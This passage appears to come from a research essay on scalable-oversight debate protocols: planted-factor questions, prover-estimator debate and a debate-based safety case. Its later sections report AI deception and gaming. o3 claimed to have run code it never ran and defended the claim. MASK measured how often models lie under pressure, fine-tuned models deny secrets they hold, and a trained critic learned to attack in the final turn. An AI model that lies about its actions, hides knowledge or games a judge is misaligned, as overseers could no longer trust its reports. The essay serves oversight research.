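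This calculation assumes that the two sets of questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling all 120 questions and dealing them out again, 100 to the debate and 20 to the test, wouldn't change the probability of any result. But if the disputed number is prime and Bob plants composites, an honest Alice can answer all 100 questions about x while her copies answer none of the 20 about y. The calculation gives this result a probability of one in 10^20, even though it is what we should expect from her.

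The judge's doubt about whether the questions are comparable therefore limits what the judge can learn from the test. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice is equally likely to be honest or bluffing, and that there is a 1% chance the questions are not comparable. Suppose also that an honest Alice has the 90% ability if the questions are comparable, and that her copies always abstain if they are not. A bluffer's copies always abstain in both cases.

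The odds that she is bluffing are about 50 to 1 after two don't-know answers and about 100 to 1 after twenty, and further questions will barely change them. If the judge's initial doubt is 10% instead of 1%, the odds never get above 10 to 1. A tester who wants stronger evidence should probably work on making the questions comparable before adding more.

### Scoring answers and abstentions

A scoring rule can discourage the copy from guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) A system that has probability p of being right can then expect to gain

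p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The table shows the expected scores on 20 planted questions, half of which have the answer "yes".

| Penalty for a mistake | Knower, 99% right | Guesser, 50% right | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 (threshold 50%) | 19.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (threshold 75%) | 19.2 | −20 | 0 |
| 9 (threshold 90%) | 18 | −80 | 0 |

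With no penalty, guessing earns 10 points more than abstaining, so training on this score would encourage bluffing. With a penalty of 3, a system that can't factor scores highest by saying so. The planted-factor challenge already has a similar effect, because a wrong answer can lose the debate and an "I don't know" has no penalty. Training under this challenge could therefore teach Alice's copies to abstain on y without changing how she argues about x.

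The rule doesn't expose the earlier bluff, because it scores only the planted questions. The tester could deduct, say, one point for each abstention, but the bluffer's copies and the honest copies would both lose 20 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats "I don't know" as a valid answer to a request to decrypt a message when decryption is computationally infeasible. It should also be a valid answer to a question about the factors of a 617-digit number.

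Scoring Alice's claims about x would not solve the problem either, even if the tester learned the factors later. Each "no" on a list of 100 ranges is at least 98% likely to be true, well above the 75% threshold. If two are false, she gains 98 points and loses 6, for a total of 92. A 99% threshold, with a penalty of 99 points for each false claim, would leave her at −100, but she could then cut the numbers into 1,000 ranges and finish with 800. Her confidence in each claim is justified, although she knows the claims can't all be true.

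Stated thresholds let the tester check for consistency. A system that answers a question when the threshold is 90% should also answer it when the threshold is 50%. The tester can also use the same threshold in the debate and in the questions to fresh copies. If the copies' answers then conflict with the debate, a difference in caution is less likely to be the reason.

### Can anyone prove that they don't know?

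If Alice could prove that her "I don't know" was sincere, the judge could rule out that she was hiding the answer. Apoorvaa Deshpande and Yael Kalai (2018) studied such proofs in *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*. They are difficult to construct because someone who knows a secret can always run the same program as someone who doesn't, and so pass any test that the ignorant party would pass.

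Deshpande and Kalai avoid this by having the prover generate the question together with a proof that she doesn't know its witness. They show how to do this for random self-reducible problems that are hard on average, using a random string that everyone trusts. They then use these proofs to build a two-message protocol that shows a statement is true without revealing its witness.

Square roots illustrate the idea. Suppose a public lottery has produced 23, and imagine that 77 is too large for anyone to factor, so nobody can find a square root of 23 modulo 77. The prover picks a number, say 3, multiplies 23 by 3² modulo 77 and gets 53. She publishes both 3 and 53. If she also had a root of 53, such as 58, she could divide it by 3 modulo 77 and get 45, which is a root of 23. Since nobody can find a root of 23, she can't have one for 53.

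In a debate, someone other than Alice supplies x, and nothing she does now can show that she never saw the factors. A proof of ignorance also needs her cooperation, so an honest system could use one to support its admission that it doesn't know, but the proof couldn't force a bluffing system to make that admission.

A weaker justification may be enough if Alice only has to argue that her ignorance is reasonable, as Irving and colleagues wanted. She could point out that no public method can factor a 617-digit number of this kind. That explains why most systems wouldn't know the factors, but she could still be an exception.

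### Why language models guess

Whether the planted-factor challenge catches a real model depends on whether its copies guess or abstain, and developers have often trained and tested models in ways that favour guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unlikely a guess is to be correct.

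Human ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which score answers during training, learn to favor confident and fluent answers because the people who rate the examples favor them. A model can then raise its reward by sounding certain.

This habit makes a model easier for Bob to catch, but developers have good reasons to remove it. If they do, the challenge will catch less. A model that admitted ignorance in ordinary conversation but still bluffed in debates would be the abstainer from the previous examples.

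In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of OpenAI's reasoning model. It found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime. The model had no tool for running code, but it said it had used a program to generate and test the number, which was in fact composite. When the user objected, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

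It is hard to say whether this was a lie. A human programmer could truthfully have given much the same account, so the model may have been filling in what a person would say, without intending to deceive. With a planted question, the tester can check the number whatever the model's motive, but the motive matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model would mislead them in a debate.

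Halstead and Westover looked for evidence of motive in a model's written reasoning. They gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a short factoring program and told it to carry out every step by hand for 6340427, which they describe as prime. A full run would try every whole number from 2 to 2518. The model then had to report whether it had skipped anything. Halstead and Westover say that difficult requests like this one frequently reveal intentional deception in the reasoning of such models, whereas in a model without visible reasoning, a false report could also come from an honest error or a wish to please. This is suggestive, but the method works only if the model's reasoning is visible and reflects what it is doing.

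### Separating lies from errors

In a larger study, *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared what 30 models said in different settings, using about 1,500 examples. They first put a model under pressure to make a false statement, for instance in a press release. Then they asked about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They treated consistent neutral answers as the model's belief.

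In this scheme, a model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and is inaccurate if its belief is false. One of the facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model consistently believes the rate was 9% and reports 9% under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. A model that answers 11.4% to the neutral questions but puts 5% in the press release has lied.

The reported lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest (the rank correlations were 0.87 and −0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Ren and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers, and when they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the model's 86.4% of the time.

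*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six ways that MASK puts pressure on models. One checks whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it generated earlier, much as o3 did over the prime.

MASK can show only a limited amount about the don't-know problem because of how it treats non-answers. Ren and colleagues recorded evasive answers and missing beliefs separately and did not count them as lies. These were common. No model was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or had no clear belief at least 27% of the time.

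Two of the behaviours that matter most in a secret-factor test would fall into this category. If Alice says "no" about a range while her copies say "I don't know" when asked neutrally, MASK would record no belief. If she has the factor 89 but says "I don't know" under pressure, MASK would record an evasion. A tester can use MASK's comparison between neutral and pressured answers, but should report these two patterns separately.

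Models sometimes withhold or misstate what they know. For example, some Qwen3 models give false answers when asked about politically censored topics in a chat, but produce more accurate ones when given plain text to continue. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for a general "truth serum", a method that would make a model's statements truthful to the best of its knowledge. The best techniques they studied were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception.

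If such a method worked reliably, "I don't know" would become much more informative. A tester could test the method by training a model to memorise the factors of a number and then deny knowing them. If the method works, the model should reveal a factor when asked again, and the tester can confirm it with one division.

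## Scoring doubt instead of planting questions

A planted question stops working when Alice's copies say "I don't know", because the judge can't tell whether to count that answer against her. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues released prover-estimator debate, which doesn't need Alice to admit anything. Bob puts a probability on each of her claims instead of picking one to dispute, and Alice gains only if she can show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

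This suits the factoring bluff, because Bob can tell the judge that he knows Alice's list of empty ranges contains an error but doesn't know where.

### A round of the protocol

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Before the first round, Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw that neither of them controls then turns Bob's probability into a "yes" or a "no". If the draw matches Alice's answer, she gets a small starting reward. Each round then goes like this:

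1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He takes them in order, and each probability can depend on how the earlier subclaims turned out.
4. Random draws mark each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and a simple program works out whether the current claim would then be true.
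5. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's estimate for it carries over, and the next round begins.

In the last round, the judge's direct ruling on the claim replaces the random draws. A fresh copy of Alice that has seen nothing else of the debate supplies the piece of evidence the judge has to read. The earlier protocols also used a fresh copy. Here it ensures that Alice's evidence comes from one consistent argument, because the copy can't adapt its answer to the path the debate took.

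The reward in each round is

s × a × (v − p).

Here p is Bob's estimate, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The stake s grows from round to round.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 70%, but Alice has good reason to think it is 90%. If she says "too low", she gains 0.2 times the stake on average. If her own best estimate is also 70%, she gains nothing on average, whatever she says. She can expect to gain only from information that Bob's estimate leaves out.

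### One per cent of doubt

Suppose the disputed number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She lists 100 intervals and says that none contains a factor. She sets the boundaries so that each interval is equally likely to contain the smaller prime. The larger prime lies outside the list, so exactly one of her interval claims is false. Bob runs a primality test and gives her main claim a probability of 0%, so Alice gets no starting reward.

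Bob then puts 1% of doubt on each interval. He can't treat the 100 claims as independent, each with a 99% chance of being true, because all of them would then be true about 37% of the time. That conflicts with his 0% for the main claim, and Alice could say "too low" and collect 0.37 times the stake.

He avoids this by letting each probability depend on the earlier draws. He gives the first claim 99%. As long as every claim so far has come out true, he gives the second 98/99, the third 97/98, and so on down to 0 for the last. Once a claim comes out false, he gives all the rest 100%. Exactly one claim therefore comes out false every time, which agrees with what he said about the main claim, and each claim still has a 99% chance overall of coming out true.

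Alice now has to pick an interval and say how Bob's 99% is wrong. If the judge can check that interval directly, her possible results, as fractions of the stake, are as follows.

| What Alice says about Bob's 99% | If the interval is empty (99 times in 100) | If it contains the factor (1 time in 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too low" | Gains 0.01 | Loses 0.99 | 0 |
| "Too high" | Loses 0.01 | Gains 0.99 | 0 |

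Under ordinary recursion, Alice would win 99 of every 100 such debates. Here she usually wins a very small amount and occasionally loses a large one. Splitting the interval again doesn't help her. If she cuts it into 100 pieces, Bob puts 0.01% of doubt on each, and she learns nothing about where the factor is.

If she can tell only that one interval has a 2% chance of containing the factor, she can pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.01 on average. If she knows the factor, she gains 0.99 from an argument she knows is false.

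For this reason, Bob has to know whatever Alice knows. A commenter asked about this under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. Irving replied that he and his colleagues had assumed for years that both debaters have similar abilities, and that the paper should have stated this more plainly. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything if the two models are similar and Bob can see her reasoning or her context. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expected her to win with arguments that Bob can't counter.

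### Small errors that add up

Bob can lie too. Suppose the disputed number really is prime, and an honest Alice defends it with the same list of 100 empty intervals. Bob puts the chance that the number is prime at 0%, and puts 1% of doubt on each interval as before. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in the first round. She can then pick any interval, say "too low", and collect 0.01 when the judge finds it empty.

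Whether Bob benefits from this lie depends on how fast the stakes grow. If they grow fourfold at each stage, the starting reward is 1/16 (0.0625), the first round's stake is 1/4 and the last round's stake is 1. Bob would lose that starting reward to Alice if he were honest, but he loses only 0.01 by lying. If the stakes grow a hundredfold instead, the starting reward is 0.0001, so he loses a hundred times as much by lying as by being honest. This gives Bob an incentive to be honest, but Alice's reward for telling the truth is tiny.

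Bob was only slightly wrong about each interval but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how much such errors can grow. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's overall probability for each subclaim can cause an error of at most ρε in the probability for the conclusion.

A majority vote can be fairly stable. Suppose Alice offers 120 pieces of evidence, of which 80 are correct, and her conclusion holds if more than half are correct. To overturn it, Bob has to make at least 20 of the 80 fail together. He can divide the 80 into four groups of 20 and make each group fail with probability ε, at different times, so that the conclusion fails with probability 4ε. He can't do better, because the average number of failures is at most 80ε, so 20 or more can occur at most 4ε of the time, which gives this vote ρ = 4.

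A conjunction, where the conclusion needs every claim to be true, is much less stable. Bob can make each claim fail with probability ε, but never two at once. With q true claims, the conclusion fails with probability qε, so ρ = q. His lie about the prime worked this way, with 100 claims and 1% doubt on each.

| Argument | What Bob has to make fail | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims, all needed | Any one claim | 100 |
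| 120 claims, 80 of them true, more than half needed | Any 20 of the true claims | 4 |
| 3 true claims, at least 2 needed | Any two claims | 1.5 |
| 100 true claims, any one enough | All 100 at once | 1 |

This definition comes from the version of the paper dated 23 July 2026, which corrects an error in the first version's main theorem. The original definition limited how far Bob could shift each subclaim's conditional probability, given how the earlier subclaims turned out. The corrected one limits the shift in each subclaim's overall ("marginal") probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the new version, found the error and fixed it with this change.

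The change matters because Bob can estimate that claims will fail together. Suppose he gives each claim a probability of 90% in the argument with three true claims, at least two of which must hold. If the claims fail independently, the conclusion has a probability of 97.2%. If he instead gives each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance of failing together, each claim still has a probability of 90%, but the conclusion falls to 85%. The protocol's rules allow such estimates, but the original definition left them out because, once one claim has failed, Bob gives the next a 50% chance of failing.

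The correction also makes it unclear how far an earlier result applies to arguments in which every step is essential. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever each point that people have to judge has enough independent evidence. The method, which goes back to von Neumann, takes a majority vote over the evidence for each point. Under the corrected definition, these votes don't make a long chain of steps stable. If a conclusion needs ten steps, and a unanimous vote supports each one, Bob can still make one step fail at a time, so ρ is at least 10.

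### The theorem and its cost

The theorem covers questions where the right answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a written argument that people could check in full if they had time. Alice splits the argument d times, with q subclaims each time, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each stage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- Completeness: if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
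- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation.

An Alice who is always right therefore earns more than one who is right 90% of the time, provided η is small enough. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, because Bob can keep Alice's payoff low even when her false argument is unstable or obfuscated.

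Completeness holds because the stakes grow. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either contradict himself in the same round or carry part of the error into at least one subclaim. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim where he is most wrong. Stability guarantees that this error is at least 1/ρ of the previous one, and the higher stake makes up for the reduction. Eventually Bob contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him, and he loses more than he saved by lying.

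For soundness, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, much as she can't distinguish planted questions from real ones. To construct them, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start by making every combination of answers to the q subclaims equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's own strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities to defeat that test, and repeat until no such test works.

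Nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists and that he is fairly small compared with Alice. Anyone using the protocol has to hope that ordinary training produces him.

Whether Bob is "fairly small" also depends on q. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3q), because he has to represent probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers. With ten subclaims per split, this factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, so the factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, but it would matter in practice.

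The payoffs are small as well. Six levels of splits, with ten subclaims per split, give a million leaves. Under ordinary recursion with random choices, Bob would find a single hidden flaw once in a million debates. With ρ = 4, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/4^7, or about one in 16,000, a much stronger training signal. With a conjunction at every level, ρ is 10 and the guarantee falls to one in ten million. An honest Alice who needs a long chain of essential steps therefore gains nothing over ordinary recursion.

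Taken literally, the bound seems to require a very large Bob even in the stable case. To tell an Alice who is always right from one who is right 90% of the time, η has to be smaller than a tenth of 1/16,000. Bob's size grows with 1/η², which is then about 27 billion, far more than the million leaves he was supposed to avoid checking. By this bound, the method saves computation only when q is greater than ρ² and the argument is extremely long. A good Bob may need far less in a particular case, such as when Alice lists 100 intervals and he only has to divide 100% by 100.

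Both guarantees concern averages over many questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. They suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. If that average stays below the level guaranteed by completeness, she isn't reliably giving correct answers with stable arguments, but the payoff doesn't show which answers are wrong.

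The guarantee also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed and that Bob then finds a good response to it (a Stackelberg game). In practice, developers would update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Barnes's objection

In a June 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The July 2026 version is still titled *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, though the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem. In a later reply, Barnes said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post.

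She argued that the original problem concerned completeness. A judge can always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled, but would then also ignore the many sound arguments that are long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones.

She explained the difference by returning to their factoring example. A single error can ruin either the proof that a primality test works or the list of ranges said to contain no factors. But the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma in the proof is correct, so they could trace a flaw to the bad step. With the ranges, they couldn't tell whether any given one contained a factor.

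Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this difference. Suppose the proof has 100 essential lemmas. Bob can put 1% of doubt on each, just as he does with the ranges, and reject the proof. Alice can show that his 1% is unjustified for any lemma she picks, but this earns her only 0.01. Her reward doesn't reflect the fact that Bob would easily have found a false lemma if there had been one.

One of the two hopes Barnes saw was that the problem might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most false claims or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. She thought counterexamples to the second reason were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate without seeing any translated texts. But she thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent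 lines of evidence.

The other hope was a protocol that accepts a long argument if the debaters could have found any flaw in it, as with the primality proof. This wouldn't reveal all of a model's knowledge, because the model may have no argument that people can follow for some of it. But it would let judges accept many sound arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

Irving agreed with her. He said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to test for obfuscated arguments, because most follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving had also said in the post that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

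Jacob Pfau, then at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why Barnes wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that she might already have known that the problem affected only completeness, or might have thought that proving a small Bob exists was too weak to be useful. Barnes confirmed the first. Pfau agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the proof but the judge can't, so they have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau didn't know what would count as independent evidence for such a question.

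Barnes also thought the stability requirement ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. She was discussing the first version, which required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The corrected theorem covers conjunctions, but with ρ = q its guarantee for them is so weak that her criticism still applies.

### Planted questions compared with probabilities

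Planted questions and prover-estimator debate both spare Bob from having to find the false claim. The table shows where they differ.

| | Planted questions | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob needs | A witness for each question, and questions that look real | Everything Alice knows, and well-judged probabilities |
| What an honest Alice needs | Correct answers about y, or an admission that she doesn't know | A stable argument in which she can answer every subclaim |
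| Main cost | Making the questions look real | Training Bob, and running many debates |
| True claims it may reject | Those of an Alice who makes a mistake about y | Those that rest on long chains of essential steps |
| False claims it may accept | Those of a bluffer whose copies say "I don't know" | Those that exploit the judge's errors, or knowledge Bob lacks |

The practical difference is clearest when the copy abstains. With planted questions, a don't-know answer leaves Bob guessing again among Alice's claims about x. In prover-estimator debate, he doesn't need to find out whether she is ignorant, because she can't gain from claims that neither of them can settle. The debate also stays on the disputed question, so the judge doesn't have to make the coupling assumption.

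Planted questions do better than prover-estimator debate when an honest argument is long. If the disputed number is prime and Alice's copies admit that they can't factor y, she loses nothing, even if her argument has 100 essential steps. Planted questions also depend less on human judgement, because the judge can check a factor by division, whereas in prover-estimator debate the judge's rulings in the last round determine who gains.

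A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post described how a biased judge could undermine this approach. Suppose the judge tends to believe claims with a positive tone and doubt negative ones. Alice chooses the wording, so she can make the judge's probabilities contradict one another. Bob then loses whether he stays consistent or agrees with the judge. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue, but said some protocols might be robust to certain kinds of error.

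Planted questions seem better for testing one system's ability on a kind of question the tester knows how to make. Prover-estimator debate is mainly a training method. It could apply to questions that nobody can plant, but it can't prove that a particular answer is dishonest.

A tester could also combine the two methods by using planted questions to check Bob's probabilities. If he puts 1% doubt on each of 10,000 planted claims that a range contains no factor, about 100 of those ranges should contain one. The tester should keep the natural mix of answers for this check, because Bob's 1% would be wrong if half the ranges contained a factor.

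Early evidence on whether training finds a good Bob is discouraging, though weak. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. They report that the models failed to learn truthful reasoning and instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They think the failure comes from a mismatch between the theory and how such models learn, not just from the models' size.

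Their setup makes that hard to judge. They trained the estimator to match labels from stronger language models instead of training it on the protocol's own reward, and those stronger models also decided the final claims. The estimator also sometimes failed to give a valid probability, at least before training. A model that small may be unable to play the game.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as false experimental results. Their sketch has four main claims:

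1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and asks a simulated human judge about each. They assume it would give mostly true answers, but running it would take far too much computation. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following one path. Obfuscated arguments would make the answers differ, because the full process would expose a false claim that the single path misses.

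Before the protocol's release, Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that it would avoid obfuscated arguments, but they listed this as an open question. They also said that the safety case should contain a proof that the debate approximates the full process. The proof that followed in June 2025 contained the error about stability, which was corrected 13 months later. A developer who relied on the first version would have had a gap in the second claim.

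The sketch also needs the answers to be stable, meaning that small errors in probabilities don't change them. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to support this and left the space for evidence blank. They argue that the gap affects usefulness more than safety, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. That may be acceptable for a research assistant if few questions are unstable. But if most research questions depend on long chains of essential steps, the system would be safe and seldom answer.

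The fourth claim is needed partly because the guarantee holds only on average. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time could still do great damage if its few errors came at the worst moments. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the sketch to settings where serious harm would take many bad actions, with the agent working in an offline data centre that the developer resets after each task. They also assume that the agent doesn't deliberately avoid good strategies during training, and say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

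Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't penalise Alice for using a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, as the human debaters did with "the iceberg". The judge rules on only one subclaim at the end and may never see the contradiction. They hope a future protocol can combine the two methods.

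## Running the test on language models

No one appears to have published an experiment that puts planted-factor questions to a language model. Guan and Hou ran a small trial of prover-estimator debate, but the planted-factor challenge is still a proposal with some theory behind it. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, though, and their results suggest how to set up a full test and where it would probably go wrong.

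### Getting a hidden answer out of a model

To study denied knowledge, a tester needs a model that certainly has the secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning open ones to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They built three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
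- One obeys an extra instruction in its prompt, written in a simple text encoding called Base64, and never reveals what the instruction was.
- One answers questions as if it knows the user's gender, and says it has no such information when asked.

The researchers first checked that each model could use its secret. The third model, for instance, had to choose between two answers when the right one depended on the user's gender. All three did much better than the same models before fine-tuning, and about as well as models that had the secret written in their prompts. A secret-factor test needs a similar check, because a model that has the factors but can't use them will look as if it lacks them.

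A smaller "auditor" model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, plus whatever a given technique had extracted. There were 1,000 exchanges for each word and gender model and 1,600 for the instruction model. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Making the model write the user's next message worked about as well. With these techniques, the auditor correctly guessed the gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time. The techniques did much worse on the secret word, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

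Cywiński and colleagues also looked for words that scored highly in the models' middle layers but didn't appear in the reply. This helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. In an earlier draft, this method did unrealistically well at finding the secret word, because the word and gender models had trained on little except their secrets. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data corrected this.

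The tester could look for a secret factor by beginning the model's reply with "The smaller prime factor of N is" and dividing N by the number that follows. A model with no secret would also write a number there, but an invented 308-digit prime is practically never right, so one success would show that the model had the factor. In the gender experiment, an invented answer is right half the time. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked the factor, since training might have suppressed the number as it suppressed the secret word. The technique also requires access that lets the tester write part of the reply. These models acquired their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, so a secret that emerges in ordinary training may be harder to extract.

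### Training models to prove their answers

A model that willingly discloses a factor is a simple case of a self-proving model, a term from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). A self-proving model answers a question and then responds to queries from a checking program, which people have written and proved reliable. The model's verifiability, β, is the probability that the program accepts the model's answer to a typical question. The program's soundness error, s, is the highest probability that it accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question and however the model behaves. A model with verifiability β is therefore right at least β − s of the time.

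The guarantee about wrong answers matters more to a judge than the model's average accuracy does. A model that gets 90% on an algebra benchmark may still be wrong about the judge's question, but the checking program almost always rejects a wrong answer to that question. When a model offers a factor and the program checks it by division, the program never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. The model can imitate records of exchanges that the program accepted, or earn a reward each time the program accepts its answer. They tried this on greatest common divisors, for which a short proof exists. For example, 7 is the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 because it divides both, and any common divisor must also divide 77 − 2 × 35 = 7. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a version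 of the first method with annotated records reached 96% verifiability.

Greatest common divisors are easy to compute, so training only has to teach the model to compute them and write out the proof. It wouldn't teach the model to factor a 617-digit number.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained both the checker and the model that has to convince it. Their main experiment used planted questions about code. They took two correct solutions to each programming problem and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test, which serves as a witness. Half of the changes were at most seven characters long.

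GPT-4o then tried to convince GPT-4o-mini, the checker, over eight rounds of fine-tuning. A checker that could question one or two provers was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone, the largest gain of any protocol compared, including debate. Hammond and Adam-Day also counted the programs that the checker misjudged ten times out of ten, since a dishonest prover would look for them. The two-prover version had the fewest. The experiment shows that someone can plant code questions in bulk, at least when the program has a known bug.

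In a second experiment, a checker had to decide whether two small networks had the same structure. It learned to pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, and became nearly perfect. A checker that couldn't send messages couldn't ask, and didn't improve. This is a small piece of evidence for letting the tester choose the challenge, as Feige and colleagues recommended on theoretical grounds.

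### What debaters learn from a weak judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant that argues unopposed produced no such gain.

In July 2026, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* described a similar experiment in which the debater could choose its own answer. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B acted as judge. The solutions became more accurate during training. They improved more than when the proposer trained on the judge's verdict alone, but less than when it trained on the correct answers.

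In the longer version of the game, however, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It even learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. These results come from one random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the unopposed proposer. They estimate that a 100-step run costs about $250, so repeating it shouldn't be difficult.

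A secret-factor test is less exposed to this, because harsh language doesn't change the result of a division. The researchers suggest penalising the critic for false criticism. The planted-factor challenge already does something similar when Bob disputes a correct answer about his own number.

It is less obvious how to score such an experiment. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would have looked excellent while providing no oversight. They propose the agent score difference instead:

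log(p_true) − log(p_false).

p_true is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p_false is the probability it assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. In a small trial with 100 questions, some of the agents had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than the judge alone.

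This measure must be adapted for a secret-factor test because most of a bluffer's claims about empty ranges are true, so it would usually treat the bluffer as honest. It seems better to compare a knower and a bluffer who make the same claim. If the judge believes each of them with probability 0.5, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is zero. If planted questions move the probabilities to 0.95 for the knower and 0.05 for the bluffer, the difference rises to 2.94.

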